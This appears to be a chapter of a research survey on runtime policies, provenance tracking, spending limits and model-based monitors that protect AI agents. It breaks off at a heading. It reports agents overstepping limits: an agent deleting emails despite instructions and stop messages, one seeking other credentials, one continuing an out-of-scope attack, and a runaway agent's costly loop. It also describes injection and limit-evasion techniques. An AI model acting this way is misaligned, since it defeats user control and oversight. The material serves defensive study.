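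Some requests leave the details to a document, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list". A policy written from this request alone would have to allow almost anything after the agent has read the list. Sapien permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves the rest of the policy blank. After the agent fetches the list, the policy-writing model uses the text to complete the policy. This is reasonable because the user chose to delegate to that document, but anyone who can edit the list can add their own tasks.

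Code can't check every condition. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of a file, code can restrict the recipient to Alice but can't check whether the email is a faithful summary. Sapien can ask a language model that one yes-or-no question, giving it the file and the proposed email. Injected text in the file might make the model wrongly answer yes, but the agent could still send only one email, and only to Alice.

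### How Sapien performed

Most tests of prompt injection plant an attack and count how often it works, so the result reflects both the defence and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They also assumed that a language model answers every question the way the attacker wants, and that any blank filled in from text the attacker controls permits everything.

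The evaluation used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The baseline was a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task.

| Attacks | Models | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| 949 on AgentDojo | four | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| 212 on Toolathlon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| 40 on 20 Toolathlon tasks | four | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

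Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon has no attacks, so the researchers wrote some that misuse the tools and data the task requires. In one, the attacker changes a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation while the agent is compiling interview feedback. Using attacks of this kind puts allowlists at a disadvantage, but a real attacker would probably use them too.

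These percentages are not comparable with the 1.0% attack success that Shi and colleagues measured for Progent, because the agent in that test could also resist an attack by itself. Sapien's figures also hold only if the model that writes the policy is uncompromised, the tools do what their documentation describes, and every call passes through Sapien. To decide whether a policy permits an attack, the researchers checked whether it forbids a tool the attack needs, replayed known attacks, and had another model search for a permitted route. They judged the remaining cases by hand, so some of the "blocked" attacks may have a permitted route that nobody found.

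More than four-fifths of the attacks that got through on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was supposed to write. On Toolathlon, the other 16% succeeded because the policy was looser than necessary. Often it limited the agent to writing in a particular code repository or folder, but not to a particular file.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

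When Sapien refused a legitimate call, it was usually because the policy's author had never seen the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". In another case, the semantic check rejected a user's change to a standing order for the rent because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment. Some policies left out a reading tool that the agent turned out to need.

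On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most refusals there blocked the one payment or email that the task required, so the agent had no other way to complete it.

Sapien also takes time. Each policy took 43 to 100 seconds to write on AgentDojo, where a task without a policy took 12 to 62 seconds on average. The overhead was smaller relative to the task on Toolathlon, where the average task time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. Checking a call took less than a millisecond unless the policy queried a model.

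Tiffany and colleagues list several problems that Sapien isn't meant to solve. If the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, Sapien isn't designed to block the deletion. If a request is vague, such as "handle my inbox", the policy will be broad and may permit harmful calls. If there are two people called Bob in the inbox, the policy for "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either. Sapien also can't stop an injection that persuades the agent to give up, since giving up involves no tool call. Schneider found the same limit, that a monitor can prevent steps but can't make the agent finish its work.

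### Tracking where data came from

Sapien records which calls the agent has made and compares the arguments of later calls with the results of earlier ones. Another approach records which data influenced each call. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this strictly. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a complete program for the task. Another model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. The software that runs the program tracks the origin of each value. Text in an email can therefore supply a value but can't add a step to the program.

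The weakness is that the program must anticipate every step. Tiffany and colleagues describe CaMeL's policies as fixed control-flow graphs, whereas a Sapien policy permits many routes to the same goal. A test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that CaMeL can severely reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With CaMeL, four models completed 18% to 31% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 65% to 88% without a defence. They completed none on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent often has to work out its next step from what it finds. However, part of the loss may come from how the researchers adapted CaMeL to their own setup.

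FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, lets the agent choose its own steps and builds a graph of events as it works. Each message, call and result is a node, and an arrow runs from an event to any later event that it may have influenced. In their main example, a user asks for a summary of a supplier's document by email. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then an internal file, then tries to send the email. FORGE applies three rules:

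```
an event is tainted   if it is untrusted text, or depends on a tainted event
an event is secret    if it is a sensitive file, or depends on a secret event
refuse a call         if it sends data outside and is both tainted and secret
```

The first two rules are recursive, so both labels spread along the arrows through any number of steps. The email depends on the supplier's document and the internal file, so it has both labels and FORGE blocks it. In a small test with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, telling the model not to leak data failed in all five trials, while FORGE stopped the leak in all five and still allowed a harmless email.

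The last rule targets prompt injection and won't stop every leak. If the tenant's agent reads only the bank statement and then posts the balance by mistake, the post is labeled secret but not tainted, so the rule allows it. A rule that blocked every post labeled secret would stop this leak, but it would also block many harmless posts.

Labels also spread too easily. FORGE can't see inside the model, so it has to assume that each output depends on everything in the conversation. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, all its later calls are tainted. Palumbo and colleagues measured what this costs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In every row below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

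| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No further protection | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of tools for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Labels on the whole conversation | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Origin of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

In the third row, FORGE enforces a strict policy from another system, FIDES, which refuses any consequential call after the agent has read untrusted text. The last row is FORGE's own policy, which checks each argument separately. It lets an agent that has read untrusted text send an email if the address comes from the user or a trusted record. The user must also have asked for that kind of action, so a request to summarize a document doesn't permit a deletion.

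Sometimes the user identifies a target only indirectly, as in "delete the largest file". The right file name then comes from the same listing as the wrong ones, so its origin can't show that it is the right one. FORGE instead works out the largest file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. It also has to take history into account, because after the deletion a new listing has a different largest file, and a rule that checked only the new listing would let the agent delete that one too. FORGE therefore refuses a deletion if any listing the agent has seen has a different largest file.

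Compared with the list of tools, FORGE's policy prevented about two more attacks in every hundred but lowered the agent's task completion rate by 11 percentage points. That may be worth it for a company's payments but probably not for someone's calendar. The attack figures also slightly understate FORGE's protection, because AgentDojo counts some blocked attempts as successful attacks. Without these, the figure in the last row falls to 0.2%. In all the remaining cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call.

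The graph is especially useful when several agents work together, because influence can pass from one to another. FORGE was tested on a group of five agents that assess whether a type of drug causes a given health problem. One of them may query a US government database of drug labels, but only after a supervisor has approved it in the current session. An approval given to an earlier copy of the agent doesn't count. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unapproved queries without FORGE and none with it, and they still got all 15 answers right with FORGE.

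Shared memory creates the copying loophole that Brewer and Nash found among analysts. An OpenClaw agent can serve several people in separate chats with one shared memory, so a fact that one person confides can appear in another's chat. Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to prevent such leaks. In another trial, they allowed a coding agent to publish its code only after security scans had covered every recent edit. A rule like this might have caught the private key that an agent published on GitHub in Adam and colleagues' example. Requiring only an earlier scan would be weaker, since the agent could add the key after the scan.

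Tests that check only the final result can miss violations of rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions. In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, an agent must verify a customer's identity before looking up products. Palumbo and colleagues examined 1,368 runs without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent looked up products first. Thirteen of these still got full marks because the database ended in the right state.

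### Reducing history to a few facts

ActGov, by Zhang and colleagues, fills in a fixed set of records before each call instead of keeping a full graph. Each record has a short list of possible values. One shows where an argument came from, such as the user or an untrusted email. Another shows whether an obligation created by an earlier step, such as getting the user's approval, is still open. The policy limits which tools each task can use, forbids some actions outright, such as following injected instructions to send data out, and delays certain other calls until a condition is met.

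Because the records have finitely many possible values, a solver can check the rules before anyone uses them. For a safety requirement A and a policy P, it searches for a combination of records r and a decision v such that

r is possible, P gives the decision v for r, and v violates A for r

If the solver finds a combination that violates the requirement, the rules have a gap and the researchers revise them. If it proves that none exists, the policy always meets the requirement. But the proof covers only the rules, not the model that fills in where an argument came from.

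In tests with four models as agents, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from 3.1–6.9% to zero on AgentDojo and from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7% on AgentDyn. The agents' task completion rate also fell, by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by up to 17 on AgentDyn.

These results depend heavily on preparation. GPT-5.5 and human reviewers refined the rules over ten rounds using half of the benchmark's pairs of tasks and attacks, and the test used the other half. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, attacks still failed, but the share of completed tasks fell from 60% to 10%. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, it fell from 76% to 22%. ActGov therefore suits a company whose agents do similar work every day. For a personal assistant, Sapien's approach of writing a policy for each request makes more sense.

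### The emptied inbox

Sapien, FORGE and ActGov all keep their records outside the agent's model. An incident in February 2026 shows why this matters. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

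Yue confirms that the agent "lost my original instruction" when her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces an old conversation with a summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This was presumably because the conversation had never grown long enough to need a summary.

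Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. A screenshot shows that the agent kept running commands while she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. She sent these messages after the deletions had begun, so the lost instruction can't explain why the agent didn't stop. Perhaps it didn't receive them until it had finished its current round of work, but we can't tell from her posts. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all. By the time she ran to her computer and killed the processes, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

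An automaton with two states, "waiting" and "approved", could have prevented the deletions. It blocks all deletions while it is in "waiting". Only a message from Yue's own account can move it to "approved", and "stop" moves it back. Compaction rewrites the text that the model reads but doesn't affect the automaton.

Schneider makes this separation a condition of enforcement, because a program that can change the automaton's state or transitions can defeat the enforcement. The agent's own remedy doesn't meet this condition. According to Windows Central, it wrote to its memory, as a hard rule, that it must get explicit approval before acting. The note may well survive the next compaction, but it works only if the model reads and follows it.

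The automaton must also recognize every way of deleting an email. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages depends on a complete list of the ways to send one, some of which may be buried deep in the system. In the screenshot, Yue's agent acts through shell commands, so a gate that checked only calls to a tool named delete_email would probably have missed the deletions.

Finally, the record has to survive a crash. Lobstar Wilde, which also ran on OpenClaw, gave away its tokens after a crash wiped its working memory. FORGE saves its graph to permanent storage with each new event and delays its decision on a call until it has processed everything that could have influenced that call. If a monitor restarts with an empty record, it should refuse risky calls until it has recovered the history, because the record would look the same if the agent had done nothing yet.

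## How should spending limits for agents be designed?

A spending limit could stop all three harmful rent payments. Suppose the tenant caps each payment at 1,500, also caps the total over any 24 hours at 1,500, and uses an account without an overdraft. The first cap stops the payment of 12,000, the second stops the repeated rent, and the bank refuses the payment the account can't cover. Spending limits are probably the most developed kind of policy that combines arguments, state and history, partly because companies already had similar limits on employees' cards.

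These caps would still let the agent pay an 80-euro power bill twice, because 160 euros is well within both. A spending limit doesn't check whether a payment is correct, so its purpose is to cap the money lost to incorrect ones.

### The parts of a limit

A complete limit has up to seven parts. For the tenant's agent, they could look like this:

| Part | Example | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Funded balance | agent's own account holds 2,000 | total loss until someone adds money |
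| Per-payment cap | at most 1,500 | loss from one mistake, such as an extra zero |
| Rolling limit | at most 1,500 in any 24 hours | combined loss from many payments |
| Count limit | at most 3 payments in any 24 hours | number of payments in a loop |
| Recipient allowlist | landlord and power company | losses to strangers |
| Review threshold | a person approves anything above 1,300 | large payments the agent makes unaided |
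| Expiry | permission ends on 31 December | time in which anyone can misuse the permission |

The funded balance is the most dependable part, because a bank or blockchain won't pay out money that isn't there, even if every other check fails. The tenant has to move some money into a separate account instead of giving the agent access to all 15,000. Automatic top-ups weaken this protection a lot, because an account that refills to 200 every night can lose about 6,000 in a month.

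An allowlist of recipients makes misspent money easier to recover, though it doesn't reduce the amount the agent can misspend. For example, a landlord who gets the rent twice will probably return the second payment. The allowlist also gives attackers less reason to target the agent, since they can't name themselves as the recipient.

### The worst case

The most useful number for anyone setting a limit is the most that an agent under an attacker's control could spend before someone stops it. Let D be a rolling cap, w the length of its window, T the time until someone stops the agent, and B the funds available in that time, including top-ups. Divide T into stretches of length w, the last of which may be shorter. There are ⌈T/w⌉ stretches, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the cap allows at most D in each. Therefore

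loss ≤ min(B, D × ⌈T/w⌉)

An attacker can reach this bound by spending D at once and again each time the window clears. With a cap of $500 in any 24 hours and $5,000 in the account, the bound grows as follows:

| Time until someone stops the agent | Cap allows | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $500 | $500 |
| 25 hours | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 7 days | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 3 weeks | $10,500 | $5,000 |

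A daily cap therefore works well when someone looks at the account every day and poorly when nobody looks for weeks. A second cap over a longer window helps with slow losses. For example, a cap of $2,000 in any 30 days would limit the loss after a week to $2,000. An expiry date also helps, because T can't be longer than the time the permission has left.

The bound assumes a rolling window. A calendar-day cap of $500 allows one payment of $500 at 11:59 pm and another at 12:01 am, so the agent can spend $1,000 in two minutes. In general, a calendar-day cap can add D to the bound, because a seven-day period, for example, can include parts of eight calendar days.

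Rolling limits can block legitimate monthly bills. Suppose the tenant sets a limit of 1,500 in any 30 days and the agent pays February's rent on February 1. In most years, that payment stays in the window until March 3, so the limit blocks March's rent on March 1. A record that May's rent has been sent, like the one-bit automaton described earlier, suits a monthly bill better than a rolling total.

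### Three wallets for agents

Cobo, Fireblocks and Circle offer digital-currency wallets with spending limits for agents. In the table, a dash means the company's guide to its limits doesn't mention the feature. USDC and EURC are digital currencies that Circle designed to be worth one dollar and one euro.

| Feature | Cobo | Fireblocks | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | in dollars or tokens | yes | in USDC and EURC |
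| Cap on the total | any 1 hour, 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days | hourly or daily | daily, weekly and monthly |
| Count limit | yes | – | – |
| Rules on recipients | allowlist | allowlist | allowlist or blocklist |
| Review threshold | yes | yes | – |
| Limit if the owner sets none | – | wallet's balance | 100 USDC a month |
| Changing a limit | fixed once active | two approvers recommended | emailed code |

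The defaults differ the most. An owner who forgets to set a limit at Circle can lose up to 100 USDC a month, or possibly that much on each blockchain the agent uses. At Fireblocks, the agent's own code has no cap, and a funded wallet pays whatever a merchant asks unless the owner has written a rule. Fireblocks therefore recommends keeping the balance small and enforcing limits on its servers, where they hold even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

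Cobo specifies that its spending limits use rolling windows. Fireblocks and Circle don't specify in their guides whether a "daily" cap resets at midnight. If it does, an agent could spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after, so a careful owner should either test when the cap resets or plan for twice the daily amount.

When Cobo refuses a payment, it reports the current total, the limit and when there will be enough room for the payment. A well-behaved agent can then wait or choose a smaller amount. An attacker can use the same information to work out exactly how much to take and when, so reporting it is acceptable only if the owner can afford to lose the full limit.

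A company with many agents has to add up their limits. Fireblocks recommends a separate wallet for each agent or team, so that one compromised agent can't spend another's money. But twenty agents with a daily cap of $500 each can still lose $10,000 a day if the same injected text reaches all of them.

These three guides describe how the products are supposed to behave, but none includes measurements of how much money the limits have saved. Such measurements are scarce. The incidents described earlier are a rough substitute, because we can consider whether a cap would have limited the spending.

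A cap of $500 per gift would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistake, but only if the cap covered the token it sent. Circle's transfer limits count only USDC and EURC, although its wallets can hold other tokens, so a similar gift of another token wouldn't count toward the cap. In Grok's case, a daily cap of $500 would have reduced a theft of at least $150,000 to $500, if the membership token the attacker reportedly sent didn't also raise the cap.

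### Eight payments at once

A rolling limit depends on a running total, so it has the time-of-check to time-of-use problem that affected the airline bookings. Suppose an agent has a cap of $500, has already spent $450, and sends eight payments of $50 in parallel. Each check reads the total before any payment has changed it, calculates a new total of $500, which is within the cap, and allows its payment. The total ends at $850.

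More generally, if n payments of at most p each run their checks at once, the total can reach D + (n − 1)p, where D is the rolling cap. With a $500 cap, for example, eight $50 payments can bring the total to $850. A per-payment cap therefore also limits how far parallel payments can exceed the rolling cap.

The remedy is to reserve the money before sending the payment, in one step that nothing can interrupt:

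```
-- reserve 50 only if the cap still has room for it
UPDATE budgets SET committed = committed + 50
WHERE agent = 'household' AND committed + 50 <= 500;
```

Here "committed" includes completed payments and reservations. The first of the eight requests raises "committed" from 450 to 500. The database handles the other seven one at a time. Each would exceed the limit, so the database leaves "committed" unchanged, and the gate therefore refuses the request.

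When a payment succeeds, its reservation becomes spending. If the bank confirms that the payment failed, the gate releases the reservation.

A rolling limit takes a little more work because old payments have to leave the total. The gate can lock the agent's budget record, add up all payments and reservations from the last 24 hours, and record the new reservation before unlocking the record. Each payment should stay in the total until 24 hours after it took effect. If the gate counted from the reservation, a payment that took 23 hours to go through would leave the total an hour after it took effect, and the agent could spend the full cap again.

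Cobo and Fireblocks don't explain in their guides how their counters handle simultaneous payments. An owner can test this by setting a low cap and sending several tiny payments at once.

The funded balance is less prone to this weakness because the bank or blockchain updates it as part of each transfer. But a program that reads the balance before paying still has the problem. The Fireblocks agent can check that a wallet has enough money before it signs a payment, but the transfer happens later, so several signed payments could each pass the check and together exceed the balance. The transfers that the balance can't cover should then fail, leaving the merchant unpaid but the owner no worse off.

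### Retries, refunds and split payments

Timeouts make reservations harder to manage. Suppose a $300 payment times out under a $500 cap. If the gate treats the timeout as a failure and releases the reservation, the agent can retry the payment. Both payments may then go through, for a total of $600.

A safer gate keeps the reservation until the payment's outcome is known. Each payment also needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries. The gate can then match the retry to the payment it has already counted, and a bank that supports such identifiers pays only once. If the agent uses a new identifier for the retry, the gate treats it as a second payment of $300 and rejects it, because the total of $600 would exceed the limit. The agent may then get stuck, but someone can check whether the first payment went through.

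When a purchase is refunded, the gate should cancel the original purchase in its record rather than subtract the refund from today's total. Suppose the agent has a $500 daily cap, bought a $500 item last month, and receives the refund today. Subtracting the refund would make today's total minus $500, and an attacker could then take $1,000 in one day. If the gate cancels the original purchase instead, the agent can still spend only $500 today, because that purchase left the 24-hour window long ago. A refund in store credit shouldn't restore any of the allowance, because the money hasn't come back to the account.

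Splitting a payment defeats any rule applied to each payment separately. If a person must approve payments above $200, an attacker can inject an instruction to make six payments of $190, or $1,140 in all. A rolling limit still caps the total, and a count limit of three would stop the agent at $570. The review threshold could also apply to the running total, so that the second $190 payment would need approval. Keeping a separate running total for each recipient would be weaker, because an attacker can have six accounts.

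Splitting spending across wallets, subagents or blockchains can also get around a limit if each has its own counter. Circle offers a global limit that applies on all the Ethereum-type blockchains it supports, but its guide doesn't make clear whether spending on different blockchains counts toward one total. If each blockchain is counted separately, a daily limit of $500 allows $2,500 a day across five blockchains.

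### Permission to take money later

Some calls move no money but let someone else take it later. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the owner of a wallet can approve another address, called the spender, to withdraw up to a stated amount. Exchanges use these approvals to collect the tokens they are swapping. A gate that counts only transfers records an approval as zero, and it also misses the withdrawal, because the spender can take the money without another call from the agent.

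When an agent submits a USDC or EURC approval, Circle counts the full amount against the agent's spending limit. A swap therefore counts once, at the approval step. This is cautious, but an agent that approves $500 for a $20 swap uses up $500 of its limit, so Circle advises approving only what each spender needs.

Circle's limits don't cancel existing approvals, and a spender can use one of those without going through Circle. The owner should add all outstanding approvals to the worst-case loss. Approvals can also build up. An attacker could get the agent to approve $500 to a new address each day, within the daily cap, and then withdraw $5,000 on the tenth day if the wallet holds that much.

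The third gap is in the list of permitted contracts, the blockchain programs that the agent may call. To approve a spender for USDC, the agent calls the USDC contract and passes the spender as an argument. Circle's contract allowlist checks the contract but not the spender, so an agent that may call the USDC contract can approve anyone. To prevent this, owners must add a separate rule on recipients, which does check the spender. An allowlist of tools has the same weakness because it checks which tool the agent calls but not the arguments.

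Missing prices cause a similar problem. Cobo applies a dollar limit by converting tokens to dollars at the market price. If it has no price for a token, it skips the dollar limit and lets the payment continue. A newly created token like Lobstar Wilde's might well have no price in such a system, in which case the dollar limit would not have applied. Cobo also supports limits in units of the token, which need no price. An owner should set both kinds of limit, or restrict the agent to tokens with reliable prices.

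### Signed mandates for one purchase

A wallet limit controls how much an agent spends but does little to control what it buys. An agent with $1,000 for concert tickets could spend it on anything the permitted merchants sell. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has allowed, to tie permission to a purchase. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, is now developing AP2 further.

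AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000 and won't be there when they go on sale. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, handles such a purchase in these steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One describes the tickets and the other sets the terms of payment.
2. The user reads and approves them on a trusted screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved.
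3. When tickets become available, the merchant signs the exact order. The agent then signs two closed mandates, which are tied to that order.
4. The merchant checks the order against the first open mandate. The provider of the payment credentials checks the payment against the second.
5. If the payment fits, the provider gives the agent a payment credential to pass on to the merchant. If it doesn't, the provider returns a signed rejection.
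6. The merchant returns a signed receipt that accepts or rejects the order, and the merchant's payment processor returns one for the payment.

According to the payments company Eco, the payment terms can include a budget, permitted payees and cards, ranges for amounts and dates, and rules on repeat purchases. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the job.

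When the user pays by card, the card network can take part in the check. It must verify the payment mandate before the agent receives a payment credential, under the same rules as the credential provider. The merchant can mark the transaction as an agent's purchase to inform the network and the bank that issued the card. If the bank has doubts, it can ask the user for further authentication, as it does with other online purchases.

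A mandate is more precise than a wallet cap. An injected instruction to buy gift cards would fail at step 4, even if the cards cost less than $1,000. Two bad seats at $999 could still pass if the user's wish to sit near the stage is too vague for code to check. AP2 lets a merchant that is unsure about such a request bring the user back to confirm it.

Mandates also have a version of the parallel-payment problem. With one open mandate for $1,000, the agent could sign $900 orders with two different sellers at once, and each seller would find its own order within the limit. AP2 forbids this by requiring the agent to wait for a rejection receipt before it presents an open mandate again. If the receipt never arrives, the agent can't try another seller, so the user may get no concert tickets but won't buy them twice.

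However, this rule relies on the shopping agent to follow it, and AP2 itself treats that agent as a potential attacker. To enforce the rule against a compromised agent, the credential provider or card network has to record which mandates it has accepted and refuse any that are presented again. This record serves the same purpose as a reservation. Budgets that cover several purchases also need such a record, because a signature proves what the user allowed but not how much of it is left.

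### Who may raise a limit

A spending limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it. Even an honest agent may respond to a refused payment by changing the settings if it treats obstacles as something to get around. PocketOS's agent similarly looked for another credential when its own didn't work.

Cobo has the strictest rule of the three companies, because nobody can change a limit once the agent's permission is active. Fireblocks advises requiring two people to approve any policy change, so that a careless employee or someone with one stolen login can't widen an agent's authority unnoticed.

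Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each new rule. The owner sets limits by typing commands, which is also how the agent operates the wallet, so the code may be the only thing that stops the agent from setting its own limits. Many assistants can read their user's inbox, and the code gives no protection if the agent can read it there. In that case, the owner should use an address the agent can't open.

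Agents can still help set limits. In AP2, the agent writes the mandates and the user signs them. Progent's rule for policy updates would work here too. A lower cap or a shorter expiry could take effect immediately, while a higher cap or a new recipient would need a person's approval.

Automatic increases to a spending cap are also dangerous. Morales, a technology journalist, describes a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap who got a bill of about $18,000 after an attacker sent 60,000 requests through a forgotten public key. Google had reportedly moved the account to a tier with a much higher cap during the attack. A runaway agent or a thief looks like a customer whose use is growing very fast, and businesses ordinarily have good reason to raise such a customer's cap.

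### Bills for computing

That customer never approved a payment, and agents can likewise run up large bills without calling a payment tool. Every request to a model costs money, and so does every rented server. In September 2026, Mandiant, Google's security firm, reported a much-discussed example in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) brought it to wider attention, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail.

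A financial-services company had an agent that looked for errors in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it tried to fix the record over and over. Although nobody had attacked the agent, in less than an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

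Each call cost a little over $3 on average, so a cap on single calls wouldn't have helped; the danger came from the accumulated calls. A rolling limit of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly half a minute at the average rate of at least 250 calls a minute. A limit of 200 calls an hour would have held the cost to about $670. A simpler rule, halting the agent after the same tool failed three times on the same record, could have stopped it even sooner.

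Churchill argues that the company lacked "a ceiling that halts, not a dashboard that reports". The difference matters because an alert, unlike a hard stop, leaves the agent running until somebody reacts. If an agent spends r dollars an hour and it takes d hours to notice and stop it, the loss is r × d. At a steady $50,000 an hour, a five-minute delay would cost about $4,200, and a one-day delay would cost $1.2 million.

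Alerts that rely on billing data can arrive a day late. InfoQ (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. Alerts on calls are therefore much faster than alerts on spending. Even an automatic block can come too late if billing data triggers it. InfoQ describes a $14,000 bill for Claude models that could have built up entirely in the hours before such a block took effect.

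To enforce a hard spending limit, a gate has to check the budget before each call. The exact price isn't known at that point, because it depends on how much text the model will produce. The gate can reserve the highest possible price, based on the longest answer it allows, and release the unused amount when the call finishes. This makes the limit slightly too strict when many calls run at once, since most answers are shorter than the maximum.

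An agent's budget should be attached to its key as well as its harness. A budget in the harness controls only calls that go through the harness, and a thief who copies the key can use it from anywhere. Only the company that issues the key can enforce a limit on everyone who uses it. Such thefts can cost more than the accounting agent did. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports on victims whose stolen access to models led to more than $100,000 in charges in one day. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes how thieves used $600,000 worth of credits on a key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR wasn't paying for the credits, and nobody noticed the theft for weeks.

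A hard stop can itself cause damage when it interrupts a job halfway. The accounting agent might change one side of a ledger entry and run out of money before changing the other. Grouping such changes in a transaction avoids this. For jobs that no single transaction can cover, the gate can refuse new work at, say, 90% of the budget and keep the rest for finishing or undoing work already started.

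## How well can a model judge whether a call is dangerous?

Ordinary code can't reliably check some conditions, such as whether an email to the landlord reports a broken boiler without also offering to pay for the repair. Sapien passes single questions of this kind to a language model. A model-based monitor uses a language model or trained classifier to decide whether the whole proposed call is acceptable.

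Such judgments matter most when a request doesn't state its limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of agents' mistakes. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Either call would have been fine after a slightly different request, and nobody can write rules in advance for every possible wording.

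### Knowing a risk and taking it anyway

The agent is itself a language model, so in principle it could make these judgments without a monitor. Older models did this badly even when they knew the danger. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they mattered. They then gave nine models three tests based on each run:

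| Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Recognize the risk in an abstract description of the action | above 98% |
| Recognize the risk in the record of the run | 60–88% |
| Avoid the risk when placed in the same situation | 5–26% |

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would pass the first two tests. The last test used situations where agents had already failed, which lowers the pass rate. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

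Still, the experiment gives a good reason to use a separate monitor. On average, the eight agents avoided the risk 14% of the time without help and 45% of the time with safety instructions. The average rose to 69% when a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action, helped by a step that restated the situation in abstract terms.

Instructions to stop when unsure also help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet improved the most, but it quit 72% of the tasks. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work.

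Newer models vary widely in how well they judge danger. For *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which no single page shows a problem. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose open-weight models and others such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's request stated the conflict in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

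The agents had nearly always opened the decisive page. One version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote down the conflict in more than 80% of its harmful runs before confirming the booking. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five setups with these models completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort did best overall, with 3.6% harm and 84% of the harmless tasks done. The strongest models have therefore narrowed the gap between recognizing a danger and acting on it, but often by completing fewer harmless tasks. Greater capability alone doesn't close this gap, since Mythos 5 continued its attack in the UK AI Security Institute's replay after judging it out of scope.

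Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They altered the internal activity of three open-weight models to make them more likely to answer "block" when asked about a call. The same alteration barely changed which call the models preferred to make. At the standard strength, its effect on that preference was 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of an alteration aimed directly at the action. Information about safety was still readable inside the models when they chose an action, so they had not lost it. If larger models work similarly, asking an agent to reflect on safety may improve its verdict without improving its behavior. A harness that refuses any call the monitor rejects doesn't depend on the verdict changing the agent's behavior.

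### What the monitor receives and what it may decide

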